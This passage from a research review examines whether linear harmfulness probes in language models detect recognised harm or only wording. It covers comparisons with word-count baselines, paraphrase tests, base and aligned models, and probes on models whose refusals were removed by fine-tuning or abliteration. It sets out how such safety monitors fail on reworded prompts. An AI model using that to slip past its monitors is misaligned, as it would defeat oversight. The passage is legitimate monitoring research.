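Lee and colleagues built such a lexical baseline by fitting a logistic regression to how often each word occurs in a prompt, with rare words weighted more than common ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on their PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and 0.992 when separating AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, a pairing that many probe studies use.

A probe's AUROC of 0.99 on AdvBench against Alpaca is therefore almost no evidence about the model, because a word counter scores just as high. The same score on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts would mean the probe had used something the word counter couldn't. After harmful fine-tuning, the frozen probes beat the top of the lexical range in 67 of 72 cells. That comparison favours the probes, because only they benefited from familiar prompts. On new prompts with Llama, the weakest probes barely beat word counts.

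Even if a probe clearly outperforms a word-count classifier, that doesn't establish that it detects harm. If "pistol" appears in the classifier's 400 training prompts and "revolver" doesn't, the classifier has no weight for "revolver". A language model gives the two words similar vectors, which the probe can use. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from similarities between words, which help it identify a prompt's topic without detecting harm. A stronger baseline would be a text classifier trained on far more prompts, or one built on sentence vectors from an unrelated model.

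### Probes on unfamiliar and rewritten prompts

*False Sense of Security* makes the most extensive case that probes detect only the wording of prompts. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two other datasets. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training, with harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench.

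| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training datasets' held-out prompts | Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

A shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful set, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma flagged 21% of harmless Dolly prompts and 22% of AdvBench prompts, so at that threshold it was hardly better than guessing. It had probably learned a difference in style. AdvBench prompts are mostly commands, like Alpaca's, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions.

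Naive Bayes classifiers, which also work from word and phrase counts, did nearly as well as the probes on held-out prompts from the training datasets. Their accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, and usually above 0.95.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, that share rose to 83% to 100%. Since the meaning was harmless both times, the probes must have been responding largely to sentence form. They also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming, so individual words mattered too.

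These experiments are convincing evidence about the probes, but weaker evidence about the models. Every training prompt written in the AdvBench style was harmful, so a probe could rely on style alone without being penalised in training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. Their evidence that the models understand harm is the models' high accuracy when asked directly, but that test used AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly and left out the rewritten prompts. A model that reacted only to alarming words could have scored well on it, although it couldn't have learned the datasets' quirks from a probe's training labels.

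*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports an even larger drop. Removing the most predictive words from prompts cut the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes relied heavily on those words. Without them, the probes ranked most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round, whereas losing the signal would have left the AUROC near 0.5. The edited prompts therefore still differed systematically along the probe's direction, perhaps because removing the words introduced a new difference.

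### Benign prompts that sound harmful

XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, so wording is a poor guide to which prompts are harmful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on the eighth, so the probes never saw the test group's alarming words in training. Tsatsos then trained probes on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench. The "hard" prompts in OR-Bench sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation, while the "toxic" prompts failed it.

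| | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | OR-Bench hard prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The best text-only classifier used short sequences of characters. A classifier using single words scored only 0.679 on XSTest, and prompt length was useless at 0.508. The probes beat the best text classifier in all eight groups for all four models, which is hard to explain if the probes detect only vocabulary.

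The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, and for Llama the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the hard prompts, which are labelled harmless. When applied unchanged to the distilled reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the hard prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The labels come from automated moderation, so some of these false alarms could be prompts a person would call harmful, though probably not a third of them.

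Even the XSTest result doesn't show whether the probes detect recognised harm or only a prompt's topic. A probe could correctly classify a question about killing a Python process as safe from its topic alone, because a model that understands the sentence represents it as unrelated to death. XSTest's safe questions about historical events are more informative, because their topics can be violent while the request is harmless. An average over all prompt types doesn't show how the probes handled those questions.

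### Untrained and unaligned models

A randomly initialised model can't recognise anything, which makes it a good control. In *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed OLMo-3-7B through 39 checkpoints, from initialisation to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they computed difference-of-means directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime. They took the harmful prompts from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

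The directions separated new prompts from the same datasets with an AUROC close to the maximum even after almost no training. Random weights still give each token its own vector, and the two datasets use different words, so a direction can separate them by wording alone. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. In some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording left other cues in place.

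They also measured AUROC between the original harmful prompts and the harmless rewrites that had fooled Wang and colleagues' probes. With grammar and length held fixed, the directions were near chance at initialisation and improved during pretraining. This is some of the better evidence against a pure wording explanation, since the wording was the same at every checkpoint but the separation grew with training. It also qualifies the result in *False Sense of Security*, because a probe can put both a bomb recipe and a bread recipe above its threshold while still giving the bomb recipe the higher score. With the rephrased versions, which differ from the originals in sentence structure, the early checkpoints again separated the two groups better than they should have.

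To test what safety training contributes, Lee and colleagues fitted new probes on three base models and their aligned chat versions, using the same prompts and chat template.

| Model | Base AUROC | Aligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |
| Words only | 0.834–0.846 | 0.834–0.846 |

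Every base result beat the top of the lexical range by at least 0.061, so pretraining alone provides a signal that goes beyond word counts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separability that survives an attack belongs to the pretrained representation. At Llama's layer 14, AUROC is 0.944 for the base model and 0.972 for the aligned model. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the harmful and harmless means are about 2.2 standard deviations apart in the base model and 2.7 in the aligned model, compared with 1.4 for an AUROC of 0.84. About five sixths of the aligned model's separation is therefore present before alignment. Alignment still helps a monitor by halving the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 5.6% to 2.8%.

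Because these probes were refit, they can't show whether the direction stayed the same. Tsatsos's frozen probes, which were trained on base models and still worked on chat models, provide some evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between base and chat models. Their probes detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench prompts, which were absent from training, in the base models and 34% to 43% in the chat versions, so alignment didn't remove the reliance on style.

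In November 2026, Mitra added a notice to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported that probes trained on the first few tokens of chat models' answers transferred to base models with an AUROC of about 0.72. If valid, that figure would suggest that signals in the answer depend more on chat training than signals in the prompt do, but given the errors it isn't evidence either way.

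Probes succeed on base models, which fits the topic explanation well. A base model has learned from its training text that some requests concern theft or explosives, but nobody has trained it to treat them differently from other requests. It may also have learned that people regard such requests as wrong, since its training text contains many moral judgements. A base-model control therefore rules out safety training as the source of the signal, but it doesn't rule out that the model recognises harm.

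### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Suppose a probe did detect a representation of harm itself. The compromised model might still make no use of it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how this can happen in a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes

first unit = i + j

second unit = i + j + k

third unit = k

output = second unit

When a network's inputs are i = 2, j = 3 and k = 4, its units hold 5, 9 and 4, and its output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that unit from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9 because nothing downstream uses it. Residual streams can also hold unused information. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes.

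In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

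When they then removed shared features from the activations, 13% to 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing probe-only features flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%, although removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score the most. The gap narrowed when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, with 12.2% flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Most of what this probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer, though some of it does matter. It is unknown whether harmfulness probes behave similarly.

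Causal tests can also miss information that a model does use. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a representation with two copies of the same information. If the probe learns one copy and the model relies on the other, changing the probe's copy has no effect, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use the information. This could happen with harmfulness probes, because Llorente-Saguer found working directions almost at right angles to each other in the same models. A low probe score can also wrongly suggest that a model does not use the information. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little information about the count from some middle-layer tokens, yet patching those tokens changed the model's answer. Probes were accurate on final-layer tokens, but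 patching those had no effect on the answer.

### Causal tests and compromised models

The best causal evidence that the probe detects recognised harm is reply inversion, in which Zhao and colleagues changed a model's stated judgement of a request by adding the harmfulness direction. Adding a direction that encoded only wording should not change that judgement. However, only a minority of replies flipped in a replication.

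In a related test, Maruyama and Pace added directions from six OLMo-3 checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from around 100,000 pretraining steps onwards raised refusals predictably, and those from after chat training worked best. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect, even though they separated the original test prompts almost perfectly. This suggests that the finished model does not use the difference those early directions pick out. However, its activations changed so much during training that an early direction may mean something else in the finished model, which could also explain the failure.

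Subtracting the later directions reduced refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal.

All these models still refused harmful requests. In their abstract and forum post, Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal persisted in models fine-tuned to accept such requests, but they describe no steering of those models. Tsatsos ran no causal tests. There seems to be no published experiment that adds or removes a harmfulness direction in a model whose refusals were fine-tuned away.

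The closest test is by Lee and colleagues, who wrote the clean model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers of compromised Llama. Few refusals returned, whereas copying in the full clean activations restored most of them. They also compressed the difference between the clean and compromised activations into a single direction, which restored few refusals in Llama and Yi-1.5-9B but could match the full copy in OLMo-2-13B. None of these experiments tests whether the compromised model still judges requests to be harmful.

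Reply inversion would directly test whether the probe detects recognised harm, because it doesn't depend on refusal. A researcher could ask the compromised model whether a cake recipe or a bomb recipe could cause harm, first without steering and then with the harmfulness direction added or subtracted. Correct answers without steering would show that the model can still make the judgement. If steering reversed those answers, the later layers would have to be using the direction to make the judgement. A lack of effect would be harder to interpret, because the model might rely on another copy of the information. The test also requires the model to answer the question as asked, and harmful fine-tuning may have taught it to supply the recipe instead.

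Reblitz-Richardson's abliterated OLMo-3 kept its moral judgement after losing its refusals. This is some behavioural evidence that a model can still recognise harm when it no longer refuses, though judging moral questions in general isn't the same as recognising a harmful request.

### How the earlier results fare

The choice of prompts determines how much weight each of the earlier results can bear.

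| Source | Change to the model | Prompts compared | Could wording explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful fine-tuning | PKU-SafeRLHF for both classes | Much of it, but most probes beat the word classifier |
| Duan | Routine updates | WildGuardMix for both classes; XSTest | Less easily on XSTest, where both classes share alarming words |
| Tsatsos | Chat training and distillation | XSTest; OR-Bench | Not fully on XSTest; largely for Llama on OR-Bench |
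| Llorente-Saguer | Abliteration | Fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca; tests included safe XSTest prompts | Much of it |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning data | One harmful dataset and Alpaca | Possibly all of it |
| Chua and colleagues | None, for the directions | AdvBench and UltraChat | Much of the separation |
| Zou and colleagues | None (jailbreaks) | Harmful and benign instructions from different datasets | Possibly all of it |

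Reblitz-Richardson's moral-content probe is also an easy case. Zhao and colleagues' four groups of prompts control well for refusal but not for wording.

Llorente-Saguer's frozen probe loses almost no AUROC after abliteration, so the edit has preserved whatever the probe detects. That is useful to an operator even when the prompts are easy, but it can't support the claim that the model still recognises harm.

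Of the tests on models whose refusals were fine-tuned away, only the one by Lee and colleagues combines a frozen probe, harmful and harmless prompts from the same dataset, and a word-only baseline. Their results on new prompts cover only one checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B. At its better layers, the probe still detects something beyond word counts. But a base model also separates such prompts well, so the probe may be detecting the topic of the request rather than recognised harm.
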